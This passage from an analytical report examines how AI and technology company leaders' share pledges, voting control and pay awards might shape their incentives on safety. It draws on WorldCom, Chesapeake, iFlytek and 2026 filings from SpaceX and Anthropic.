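Between 1999 and 2002 WorldCom's staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. Most of them reduced the company's reported line costs, its expense for carrying calls and data. In 1999 and 2000 the finance department improperly used $3.3 billion of reserves to lower this figure. When the large reserves ran out, it began recording line costs as investments.

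The false line costs began with the second quarter of 1999, when the share price was at its peak and many months before the margin calls of 2000, so those calls can't explain how the fraud started. They may have added to the pressure later, since Beresford and colleagues note that the largest part of the fraud took place when Ebbers most needed a high share price to avoid margin calls he couldn't meet. But Ebbers had also led investors to expect double-digit growth, and the board had created a bonus plan that rewarded short-term revenue growth. Jensen's theory of overvalued shares would fit these facts even if Ebbers had never borrowed.

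The investigators concluded that they had no basis "either to attribute or not to attribute" the fraud to Ebbers's personal finances. They couldn't interview Ebbers or Sullivan, and they had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the line costs recorded as investments, though Sullivan said Ebbers knew. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005 but didn't have to decide his motive.

The investigators were more confident about how the loans affected the board. The pay committee discussed Ebbers's finances at 26 meetings in about 18 months, and two of its members went with him to ask Bank of America to accept other collateral, but the bank refused. Beresford and colleagues argue that employees won't take concerns about a chief executive to a board they see using shareholders' money to rescue him. Finance staff who suspected the fraud mostly kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. After a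 similar rescue, an engineer with doubts about an AI system might also decide not to go to the board, even if the leader never meant to discourage anyone from speaking up.

A lender may be lenient with an executive to win business from the executive's company. According to eWeek, a technology magazine, WorldCom's bankruptcy examiner said that the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney gave Ebbers unusually generous help with loans in return for WorldCom's business. A bank that hopes to manage an AI company's share sales might be slow to make a margin call on the company's founder, which would leave the founder under pressure for longer.

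US law has since banned listed companies from making such loans to their executives, partly because of WorldCom. A board can still use a share buyback to support the value of the shares a borrower has pledged, and the Taiwanese studies suggest some boards do.

### Aubrey McClendon at Chesapeake Energy

Aubrey McClendon's lenders acted much faster. McClendon was the co-founder and chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, then the largest US producer of natural gas. On 10 October 2008 the company announced that he had been forced to sell almost all of his shares over three days to meet margin calls (Chesapeake Energy, 2008).

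*Margin Calls Wipe Out Chesapeake CEO Holdings (CHK)* (McIntyre, 2008) put McClendon's holding on 30 September at more than 33.4 million shares, worth about $1.2 billion at that day's price of $35.86. On the day of the announcement the shares closed at $16.52, a fall of 54% in ten days, after trading as low as $12. The stock market was also falling at the time, so these prices don't show how much of the drop came from his sales.

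Unlike Ebbers, who had spent heavily on other businesses, McClendon had often borrowed to buy more shares in his own company. CBS News counted purchases of more than 11 million shares for about $319 million between September 2002 and April 2008, and another 2.45 million shares for $108.4 million, or about $44 each, from April to June 2008.

Borrowing to buy more shares leaves an owner with little to draw on if the price falls. Suppose a founder has $60 million of stock and borrows $40 million to buy more. If the price falls by 54%, the $100 million of stock is worth $46 million, and the founder has $6 million left after repaying the loan. Without the loan, the founder would have had almost $28 million. A founder who had instead kept the borrowed $40 million in the bank could use it to repay the lender on demand.

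In a statement that Hart Energy published, McClendon blamed the worldwide financial crisis for the sales and said they in no way reflected his view of Chesapeake's prospects. He described his purchases on margin as a sign of complete confidence in the company. He may well have been sincere, but his confidence didn't make the loans any safer. The case documents only a forced sale, because neither the statement nor the company's announcement connects the loans to any decision about drilling, spending or disclosure.

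The sale also changed McClendon's incentives. Before the sale, he gained or lost about $12 million for every 1% move in the share price. Within days that figure was close to zero, apart from any options or unvested stock. A board that relies on a leader's large stake to encourage care could lose that safeguard during a crisis, just when it needs the leader to think about the company's long-term value.

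### Liu Qingfeng at iFlytek

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese company that develops speech technology and a large language model called Spark. In 2021 he arranged to buy new shares from the company. When the securities regulator asked how he would pay for them, iFlytek and its broker, Guoyuan Securities (2021), disclosed in their reply that he had already pledged 5.5 million shares, or 5.6% of his direct holding.

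That July he bought 70.4 million shares at 33.38 yuan each, according to iFlytek's notice on the end of their sale restrictions (2023). They cost 2.35 billion yuan in total. *iFlytek's Chair Pares Stake; Chinese AI Firm Releases Latest Large Language Model* (Liao, 2023) reports that Liu borrowed 2.3 billion yuan through a pledge to pay for them, and that the market price was then between 55 and 68 yuan. The money went to iFlytek, so the pledge funded the company, and pledges of that kind looked most favourable in the Chinese studies. Liu's pledge also strengthened his control.

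The loan came due in 2023, while iFlytek was promoting Spark as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

| Date | Liu's shares and loan | iFlytek's claims and products |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | The shares bought in 2021 become saleable | |
| 6 May | | Launches Spark |
| 20 June | Share price peaks at 81.9 yuan | |
| 30 June | Holds 168.3 million shares, 20.24 million of them pledged | |
| Early August | | Half-year report forecasts that Spark will match ChatGPT by 24 October |
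| 14 August | iFlytek announces that Liu has sold 1.7% of the company to repay the loan | |
| 15 August | | Releases an upgraded Spark |
| 31 December | Holds 128.3 million shares, with no pledge listed | |

iFlytek's half-year report summary (2023) contains both the forecast and the pledge. The company promised that on 24 October Spark would be better than ChatGPT in Chinese and equal to it in English, but did not name a test or specify a version of ChatGPT. Liu sold shares after investors had read the forecast and more than two months before anyone could check it.

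iFlytek said it had announced the sale after the half-year report and before the upgrade to avoid affecting the share price. The order of events partly supports that explanation, since a leader who wanted to profit from the upgrade could have waited for it. But the half-year report had already given the upgrade's date and described its new features.

### How much the share price mattered to Liu

The filings allow a rough estimate of the share price Liu needed. According to iFlytek's annual report for 2023 (2024), directors may sell only 25% of their shares in a year. Liu's limit was 42.1 million shares, and he sold 40.0 million, or 95% of it. To raise 2.3 billion yuan within the limit, he needed an average price of at least 55 yuan, before any tax.

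In the year to June 2023, iFlytek bought back its own shares at prices between 32 and 45 yuan. Even at 45 yuan, Liu would have raised only about 1.9 billion yuan by selling up to his limit. By mid-August the shares traded at about 64 yuan, and Liao attributes the year's rise to the boom in large language models. The boom thus made it possible for Liu to repay the whole loan by selling his own shares in a single year. He had other options, though, because a company he controlled owned another 57 million shares, and he might have arranged a new loan.

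These figures show that Liu had an incentive to support optimistic forecasts, but not that the incentive motivated him. He agreed to the loan more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have timed it to fit the AI boom. He also sold when the price was 22% below its June peak. Even without the loan, each 1% rise in the share price would have added about 107 million yuan to the value of his direct stake, so he would have gained from optimistic forecasts anyway. iFlytek also disclosed some bad news, a 74% fall in half-year profit, in the same report as the ChatGPT forecast.

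The buyback is similarly ambiguous. iFlytek spent 759 million yuan on it while Liu's loan was outstanding, and said it wanted to raise investors' confidence and use the shares for employee pay. The buyback may also have supported the value of Liu's collateral, but iFlytek spent more than the 500 million yuan minimum it had announced, unlike some of the Taiwanese companies with heavy pledging.

Liu's pledge also looked smaller than his debt. The 20.24 million pledged shares were 0.9% of the company, well below the 2.5% at which Shen and Zhang found borrowing costs rising. Even at the June peak, they were worth only 1.7 billion yuan, less than the original loan. Liu may have repaid part of the loan by then or given the lender other security. But his August sale would have raised 2.3 billion yuan at about 10% below the market price, a plausible discount for the block trades he used. So most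 of the loan was probably still outstanding, and an investor who looked only at the number of pledged shares could have badly underestimated his debt.

### Why failures dominate the record

WorldCom and Chesapeake are well known because things went wrong, but most of the loans in Fabisik's US data never made the news. Suppose that 1% of leaders commit fraud, whether or not they pledge shares. Someone who looked for fraud among 1,000 leaders with pledges would find ten striking cases, even though pledging made no difference to the risk.

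Failures also leave better records. Investigators could read WorldCom's board minutes, a lawyer's notes and millions of pages of other documents because the company had collapsed. Nobody publishes such records when a founder quietly repays a loan or a board refuses to help with a margin call. This selection could also hide some harm, because a case would be missing if a founder delayed bad news until the share price recovered and nobody noticed.

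Liu's case is useful partly because it didn't end in a collapse. But it covers one company during one boom, and rivals whose leaders had no loans may have made equally bold claims about their models. A fairer study would include every AI company leader who disclosed a pledge in a given year, whatever happened next, and match each with a similar leader who had no loan. Researchers could compare how often each group's forecasts came true and check whether the borrowers' forecasts became more modest after they repaid their loans.

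## What filings show about SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle

iFlytek's filings gave the number of shares Liu Qingfeng had pledged but left investors to guess how much he still owed. US filings have the same gap, although they reveal a great deal about votes and pay.

### What US companies have to publish

A listed US company must disclose how many shares each director and top executive has pledged, usually in a footnote to the ownership table in its proxy statement. It doesn't have to disclose the size of the loan, the share price that would trigger a margin call, or whether the lender can claim the borrower's other assets. Those facts largely determine whether a pledge encourages caution, risk-taking or silence.

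A company must disclose its policy on hedging by staff and directors, meaning trades that pay off if the share price falls, or say that it has none. It doesn't have to ban hedging. Insiders must normally report their own hedges within two business days. A founder with $1 billion of stock who has hedged half of it has the incentives of someone with $500 million, so the ownership table alone can overstate a founder's exposure to the share price.

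Companies must also publish the value of top executives' stock and option grants and explain the main conditions. They can leave out a specific performance target if revealing it would help competitors. A company could therefore reward an executive for meeting an AI safety target without disclosing the target.

Unlisted companies can generally keep details of executive pay, share pledging and founder control private. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was unlisted when it granted him a large stock award in November 2025. The terms appear in the prospectus of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares that June.

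Since March 2026, directors and officers of foreign companies listed in the United States have had to report their share trades as American insiders do, though these reports don't include the terms of their loans. The SEC has been reconsidering its pay disclosure rules since a public meeting in June 2025. Shorter disclosures would save companies money but could make safety conditions on executive pay harder to find.

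### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares.

Press reports of Musk's voting power differ. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put it at 85.1%, while The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had reported about 79% a month earlier. Most of the difference comes from whether one counts 350 million shares that Musk could buy with options. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed on 3 June 2026, includes them, but its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, published in Europe two days later, leaves them out.

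| Shares counted as Musk's | Votes before listing | Votes after listing |
|---|---|---|
| All his shares, plus 350 million under option | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| All his shares, without the options | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| The same, using an older count of SpaceX's shares | | 82.3% |
| Only shares he has already earned | 80.1% | 79.1% |

The figures after listing include the extra shares that the underwriters (the banks selling the stock) bought under their option, according to SpaceX (2026). The bottom row and the 84.3% in the top row are calculations from the share counts in the S-1/A. The "older count" is from the end of March, when SpaceX had about 93 million more Class B shares.

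Musk has majority control under every method. The bottom row matters because 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted stock that he hasn't earned and may never earn. He can already vote those shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He would have control without them, but they let him sell more of his other shares without losing it.

Musk's ownership is unusually large for a founder with extra votes. Excluding shares he had not yet earned, he owned about 40% of SpaceX after the listing, and his share of the votes was roughly twice his share of the profits. The average ratio in Masulis and colleagues' sample of dual-class companies is similar, at 2.2, so their findings about wasteful spending don't suggest that SpaceX would be much more wasteful than other dual-class companies.

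At the offering price of $135, Musk's earned shares were worth about $640 billion. Including his options, each 1% change in the price would change his wealth by about $6.9 billion. The options let him buy shares for $8.40 each, so their value moves almost dollar for dollar with the share price.

A safety programme that cost SpaceX $1 billion and brought it no benefit would reduce the value of Musk's shares by about $400 million. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost him about $35 billion. A disaster that destroyed the company would cost him far more, but his shares would not lose value from harm that didn't affect SpaceX's shareholders financially.

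### The Mars and data centre awards

In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted Class B shares in 15 equal parts. Each part vests only if SpaceX reaches a set market value, ranging from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. Musk must still work for the company when the board certifies that it has met both conditions. The award has no time limit (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*).

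The other award began at xAI and originally depended only on valuation, giving Musk 0.2% of the company in shares for each of 12 targets met. By March 2026, he had earned 25.2 million SpaceX shares, worth $3.4 billion at the offering price. That month, the board cancelled the award, including the shares he had earned, and replaced it with 302 million restricted shares in 12 parts, with valuation targets from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. These shares vest only if SpaceX also completes data centres in space that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year". If that refers to electrical power, it is nearly 30 times the world's average electricity use.

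Neither award, as SpaceX describes it, has a condition about AI safety or the safety of the company's rockets or workers. SpaceX's top executives also have no annual bonus, so they have no equivalent of the security category in Microsoft's bonus plan. The clawback policy that SpaceX planned to adopt follows the stock exchange rules on misstated accounts, whereas Boeing's also covers product safety.

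Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX discusses AI safety as a legal and commercial risk. It warns that misuse of its AI systems could bring lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation, and that preventing this could require substantial spending on testing and other safeguards. The board could have made some of Musk's pay depend on that work. A good condition would have been hard to write, for the reasons given earlier about rare catastrophes, but the board was willing to set unusual conditions, such as those about a city on Mars.

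The March change probably reduced one bad incentive. Under the old terms, Musk could have earned shares if a burst of enthusiasm about AI had lifted xAI's valuation for long enough. A high valuation is no longer enough. At its offering price, SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion, above three of the Mars award's value targets and two of the other award's, but Musk had earned nothing from either award.

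Musk still profits from any rise in SpaceX's share price through the shares he already owns. If an exaggerated claim lifted SpaceX's value from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, the company would pass another target in the Mars award, but he would receive no new shares without a colony. His existing shares would gain about $72 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the Mars award could be worth several hundred billion dollars, but even if all of it vested, it would add about a fifth to the number of shares he has earned. His existing stake therefore probably affects his incentives much more than the awards do.

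The data centre condition could matter more for AI than the Mars condition, because it rewards Musk for building huge computing capacity. If SpaceX slowed its AI development because of safety test results, it might need less of that capacity, and Musk might wait longer for his shares. But the target is so distant that delaying one model by a few months would barely change his chance of reaching it.

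Other SpaceX executives have more conventional incentives. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, received options valued at $83 million in 2025, most of which vest between September 2027 and September 2031. Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, has options that vest as the company meets targets for profit and for the costs of reaching orbit and providing satellite internet. Armstrong and colleagues' results on misreporting suggest that these grants deserve attention too. The cost targets could also put pressure on safety budgets, unless the company counts safety spending separately.

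### Musk's pledged and locked-up shares

Musk had pledged 237,530 Class A shares as security for personal debts, according to SpaceX. They were worth about $32 million at the offering price and made up 0.005% of the shares he had earned. Nothing in the research on pledging suggests that a loan this small would affect how he runs the company. Luke Nosek, a director who was due to join the committee that sets executives' pay, had pledged ten times as many shares, about 7% of his holding.

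The terms of the listing also limit new loans against Musk's shares. For 366 days after the date of the final prospectus, he can't sell, pledge or hedge them without the consent of Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter, with a few exceptions such as gifts. A lender whose loan was already in place at the listing can still seize and sell the collateral. The restrictions end for all of Musk's shares on the same day in June 2027.

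During that year Musk has less to gain from a brief rise in the share price, because he can't sell into it. Stein's model predicts more pressure as the end of that year approaches, if he plans to sell or borrow soon afterwards. Even then, US rules for insiders would limit his open-market sales to about 74 million shares every three months, or the average weekly trading volume if that is higher. At $135 a share, selling 74 million shares would bring in $10 billion and use only 1.5% of his earned stake.

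Under an unusual rule in SpaceX's charter, a Class B share becomes a Class A share if its owner pledges it, with some exceptions, which cuts its votes from ten to one. This resembles Taiwan's 2011 law, which took votes away from heavily pledged shares. But Musk also owns 849 million Class A shares, worth $115 billion at the offering price, and could pledge those without losing any votes. If a lender later sold them all, he would still have about 82% of the votes, so the fear of losing control would have little effect on him.

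### Tesla and the purchase of Twitter

Semafor noted that Musk has a weaker position at Tesla, the electric car company he also runs, than at SpaceX, and that he has complained about not having enough say there. He owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025, when its shareholders approved a new award of about 424 million restricted shares, roughly 12% of the company. The award has 12 parts, with market value targets from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion.

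For each part, Tesla must also reach one of 12 business targets. Eight concern profit. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software, one million humanoid robots delivered and one million robotaxis in service. Musk can meet some of these targets much sooner than he could populate Mars, so they probably influence decisions more. None of the targets measures crashes or injuries. A serious accident could slow sales and delay his reward, but a small risk that customers accepted would not affect it.

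Tesla's policy also caps Musk's borrowing against his Tesla shares at $3.5 billion or 25% of the pledged shares' value, whichever is lower. In 2024 he had pledged about 238 million shares. At an illustrative price of $400, they would be worth $95 billion, and the most he could owe under the policy would be less than 4% of that. The price would have to fall by more than 90% for a loan of that size to reach the 60% ceiling in the earlier examples. Looking only at the number of pledged shares could therefore greatly overstate his debt.

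Musk nearly took out a much riskier loan in April 2022, when he agreed to buy Twitter (now X) for $44 billion. Banks committed to lend him $12.5 billion against Tesla shares worth five times as much. The lenders could have made a margin call if the loan reached 35% of the collateral's value, which would have happened if Tesla's share price fell about 43%. He replaced the loan with other financing in May. By the end of the year Tesla's shares had fallen more than 60%, enough to allow a margin call if he had kept the loan.

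Musk instead sold about $23 billion of Tesla stock in 2022. Twitter borrowed another $13 billion, which was owed by the company rather than by Musk personally. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that SpaceX had also lent Musk $1 billion around the time of the purchase, and that he repaid it within weeks. The loan was legal because SpaceX was unlisted. Since listing, SpaceX has been subject to the US ban on personal loans to executives, which was introduced after WorldCom's collapse.

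In March 2026 a jury found that two public statements Musk made in May 2022 had violated a securities fraud law, but it rejected claims about a third statement and a wider scheme. He challenged the judgment, and the matter was still before the court when SpaceX filed its prospectus. The case concerned people who sold Twitter shares while he was trying to buy the company. A buyer gains from a lower share price, whereas a founder who holds shares gains from a higher one, so the verdict is poor evidence about the effects of large shareholdings.

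### What other SpaceX shareholders can do

Pension funds have objected to SpaceX's governance, as they often do when a founder has extra votes. They tend to hold shares for decades, and many buy every stock in a market index, so they can't easily avoid a company as large as SpaceX. The prospectus gives them several reasons for concern.

The Class B shareholders elect five of the eight directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive and chairman, a right with no expiry date. In practice, nobody can dismiss him without his consent. He can pass Class B shares to relatives and family trusts without losing the extra votes. SpaceX also uses an exemption that lets a company with a controlling shareholder put non-independent directors on its pay committee. One of the three members it named is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts totaling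 about $20 billion.

SpaceX shareholders will find it hard to challenge decisions they dislike. To make a formal proposal on most subjects, they must seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 21%, so they would have to ask him. To sue the directors on the company's behalf, they need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. They would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a similarly serious breach. The company's rules also bar class actions unless it agrees to one, and send disputes to a Texas business court or, if that court won't hear them, to private arbitration.

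These limits matter for safety because shareholders have used such lawsuits to hold directors responsible for dangerous products. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, public pension funds from New York and Colorado led a suit accusing Boeing's directors of neglecting aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million in 2021. A pension fund that believed SpaceX's board had ignored warnings about a dangerous AI system probably couldn't bring a similar case. Very few funds own 3% of a company that large, and careless oversight wouldn't be sufficient grounds for a suit.

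SpaceX argues that its rules discourage "coercive takeover practices and inadequate takeover bids" and encourage potential buyers to negotiate. It expects the limits on lawsuits to make courts apply Texas law more consistently. It says the Mars award will encourage Musk to pursue the company's long-term goals, and that its leadership structure is appropriate for now.

The takeover argument is weak because nobody could buy control of SpaceX against Musk's wishes even without these extra rules. The argument about long-term goals is better. Reusable rockets took years of expensive failures, and Kim and colleagues found that companies produced more patents after founders gained secure control. But Cremers and colleagues found that unequal votes had an early benefit only at companies with founders younger than 49. Musk was 54 when SpaceX listed, and the company was 24 years old.

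Musk could use his control to protect safety work or to override it. The share structure doesn't show which is more likely, so xAI's safety record is better evidence.

### Founder votes at Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 61% of its votes but owns only about 13% of its shares. His control is almost as secure as Musk's at SpaceX, but he bears a much smaller part of any loss. He takes a salary of $1 a year and receives no new stock, so nearly all his financial incentives come from shares he has owned since Meta's early years.

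In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of his shares. News reports often say he has "pledged" the shares, meaning this promise rather than a loan. Giving shares away would normally reduce his votes, so the promise could affect his control. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed a new class of nonvoting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep his voting majority. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017.

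In 2026 Meta gave several senior executives, but not Zuckerberg, stock options with exercise prices far above the market price. The most demanding would pay only if the company's value rose to about $9 trillion. Such options pay nothing after modest success, so they resemble price targets that executives can reach only by gambling. Meta's executives also own a lot of ordinary stock, which should make them more cautious. But the grants go against the general move away from options, and the recipients decide how Meta builds and sells its AI systems.

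Alphabet, the owner of Google, separates control from management. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes between them but only about 12% of the shares, counting non-voting shares. If Alphabet spent $10 billion on safety with no return, they would lose about $1.2 billion together, while Musk would lose about $4 billion from the same decision at SpaceX. This makes it easier for them to pursue goals other than profit, whether or not those include safety. Neither has a majority alone, so they also need to agree with each other.

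Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, is a hired manager with a very small percentage of the votes. In 2026 Alphabet gave him a three-year package worth up to about $690 million. Much of it depends on how Alphabet's shares perform compared with those of other large companies. Some depends on the value of Waymo, its self-driving car business, and Wing, its drone delivery business. A fatal Waymo crash could make investors value the business less and so reduce that part of his pay, which gives him some incentive to support physical safety. He has no equivalent stake in Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory.

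Relative performance targets also discourage a chief executive from delaying alone. If every AI company paused for three months of testing, Alphabet's position compared with its rivals might not change, and Pichai would lose little pay. If only Alphabet paused, its shares could fall behind, and he could lose much more.

### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Every share has one vote, the largest holders are fund managers, and chief executive Satya Nadella owns about 0.01%. Shareholders can replace the board, which can replace him. Microsoft bans its directors and executives from pledging shares, so a margin call on them isn't a concern. Nadella's stock awards, described earlier, are worth far more than the part of his bonus tied to security.

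Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, chairman and technology chief, has the largest known share pledge among leaders of these companies. Oracle mostly builds data centres and rents them out, including to companies that develop advanced AI models. Ellison owned about 41% of Oracle's shares in September 2025 and had pledged 346 million of them, about 30% of his stake and 12% of the company. That is well above the levels that seemed to worry lenders in Taiwan and investors in the United States. Oracle has said he uses the loans to fund personal business ventures.

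Oracle's share price fell from about $300 in September 2025 to less than $200 that December, as investors worried about the cost of its data centres. A founder who had borrowed 40% of the value of his pledged shares at the September price, with a limit of 60%, would have faced a margin call. Ellison's loan terms aren't public, but he had about 800 million unpledged shares that he could have added as collateral, so a forced sale seems unlikely unless the price falls much further. If one happened, it could be very large.

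Ellison could also borrow against his shares in Tesla and SpaceX. Investors value both companies partly for their AI plans, so their shares might fall at the same time as Oracle's. Those pledges wouldn't appear in either company's ownership table, because he isn't a director, an executive or a holder of more than 5% of either company. US rules don't require anyone to publish his total borrowing, so an investor would have to add up loans from several sources to know how much financial strain he was under.

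Larry Ellison's influence over AI safety is less direct than Musk's or Zuckerberg's, because Oracle's customers decide how to train and test their own models. But Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres and needs those customers to keep buying computing power, so it would lose money if they slowed down for safety reasons. Oracle faces this risk whether or not Ellison has a personal loan, though a large share pledge adds to what he could lose.

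The table uses 2026 figures for SpaceX and the latest figures cited above for the other companies. Musk's stakes exclude shares he hasn't earned, but his voting power at SpaceX includes the votes from those shares.

| Leader and company | Stake | Votes | What new pay depends on | Known pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceX | About 40% | 83.5% | Market value, plus a Mars colony or orbital data centres | 237,530 shares |
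| Musk, Tesla | About 20% before the 2025 award | About 20% before the 2025 award | Market value, plus profit or product targets | About 238 million shares in 2024, with loans capped at $3.5 billion |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | About 61% | No new stock | None known |
| Page and Brin, Alphabet | About 12% together | Just over 50% together | No new stock | None known |
| Pichai, Alphabet | Well under 1% | Well under 1% | Relative share performance, value of Waymo and Wing, time in the job | None known |
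| Nadella, Microsoft | About 0.01% | About 0.01% | Growth, shareholder returns and, for a small part, security | Banned by company policy |
| Ellison, Oracle | About 41% | About 41% | Mostly his existing shares | 346 million Oracle shares in 2025 |

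## What filings and reports show about Anthropic and OpenAI

Musk and Zuckerberg each own a very large stake and can each outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic's seven founders share control and together own about a tenth of the company, most of which they have said they will give away. OpenAI's chief executive has almost no stake in the company. If shareholdings are a large part of what pushes AI leaders to hurry, that pressure should be weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI, unless it affects decisions in some other way.

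### Seven nearly equal stakes

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the founders' holdings from the prospectus. They range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Chief executive Dario Amodei has 240.6 million. At the offer price, each stake was worth between $19.2 billion and $20.3 billion, so each founder gains or loses about $200 million when the share price moves by 1%.

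Options make up less than 1% of each founder's stake, so the founders have almost the same incentives as ordinary shareholders, and the findings on options and risk hardly apply to them.

Anthropic's seven cofounders appear to receive equal pay. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units in February 2026, and another 537,000 units in July. The units vest quarterly over several years if the Amodeis stay at the company. Anthropic discloses pay only for these two, but the other five founders hold identical numbers of options and units that were due to vest by late November, so they probably got the same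 grants.

At the offer price, one founder's 2026 grants cover about $360 million of stock before subtracting the options' exercise cost, which is less than 2% of the stock the founder already owned. As with Musk, the founder's existing shares matter far more than the new grants.

Equal pay means that no founder has to move from safety research to product work to be paid more. Chris Olah, who leads research into how AI models work internally, earns as much as the founder in charge of computing power. But equal pay also means that Olah, like the other founders, has about $20 billion that depends on the share price.

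After the offering, each Anthropic founder owned roughly 1.3% of the company, counting all shares it may have to issue. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on safety work that brought no return, each founder would lose about $13 million. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each about $1 billion. As at SpaceX, such a delay would cost the founders far more than the safety spending, though the sums are much smaller than Musk's.

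The seven founders can't yet profit much from a brief rise in the share price. All seven were listed as possible sellers in the offering, but existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares. Even if the founders had sold all of those, they would have sold only 1.4% of their combined holding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they must wait up to 365 days from 18 November to sell the rest, although some shares may become saleable after about 180 days. The restriction could also end early, after the company publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027. If any of the founders planned to sell a lot, Stein's model would predict the most short-term pressure around those dates.

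### One share with half the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its common stock into five classes, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
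| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

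This structure protects against one reckless or stubborn founder better than SpaceX's does, but it protects less well against a mistake that all seven have the same reason to make, since changes in the share price affect them almost identically.

The founders' percentage of the votes is at least five times their percentage of the shares, a ratio well above the average in Masulis and colleagues' sample. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board, whereas most such founders do so themselves. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Its members include Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the trust as outside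 lawyers, presented it as a new way to make corporate governance serve safety.

A trustee with no shares loses no money when delaying a release lowers the share price, but the trustees don't make most release decisions. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve it only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risks other companies already create. In most cases, then, someone with a $20 billion stake helps make the final decision, and the trust's influence comes through the directors it has chosen.

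*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the company published the trust's details, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of investors remove the trustees. They think Anthropic had good reason to want one. They argue that guardians with powers similar to the trustees' at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

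The prospectus came out five months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. On that reading, a group made up mostly of people with a lot of Anthropic stock could overrule the disinterested trustees. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so someone who leaves for a rival over a safety dispute also loses the vote those shares carry.

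Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma reports that to sue, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those shares made up half of the company's roughly $1.5 trillion value, the minimum holding would cost about $75 billion.

### The promise to give away 80%

Each founder has promised to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy. The company describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give the shares or who will receive them. At the offer price, the gifts would total about $112 billion.

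If a founder keeps the promise, a safety delay that lowers the share price by 5% would cut the wealth they keep by about $200 million instead of $1 billion. That seems to greatly reduce the pressure to launch quickly.

The other $160 million goes to causes the founder has chosen, so a higher share price still means a larger gift. A founder who values a dollar given away half as much as a dollar kept would value a 1% rise at $40 million plus half of $160 million, or $120 million. A founder who values both dollars equally has the same incentive as before the promise. The incentive falls to $40 million only for a founder who doesn't care about the gift at all, and such a founder would have little reason to keep a promise they can revoke.

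A donor may also be more willing to gamble. In the earlier example, most people would take a certain $620 million over a 90% chance of $700 million. But a charity that buys vaccines could use the last $80 million nearly as well as the first $80 million, so someone who planned to give everything away might reasonably prefer the gamble, which is worth $10 million more on average.

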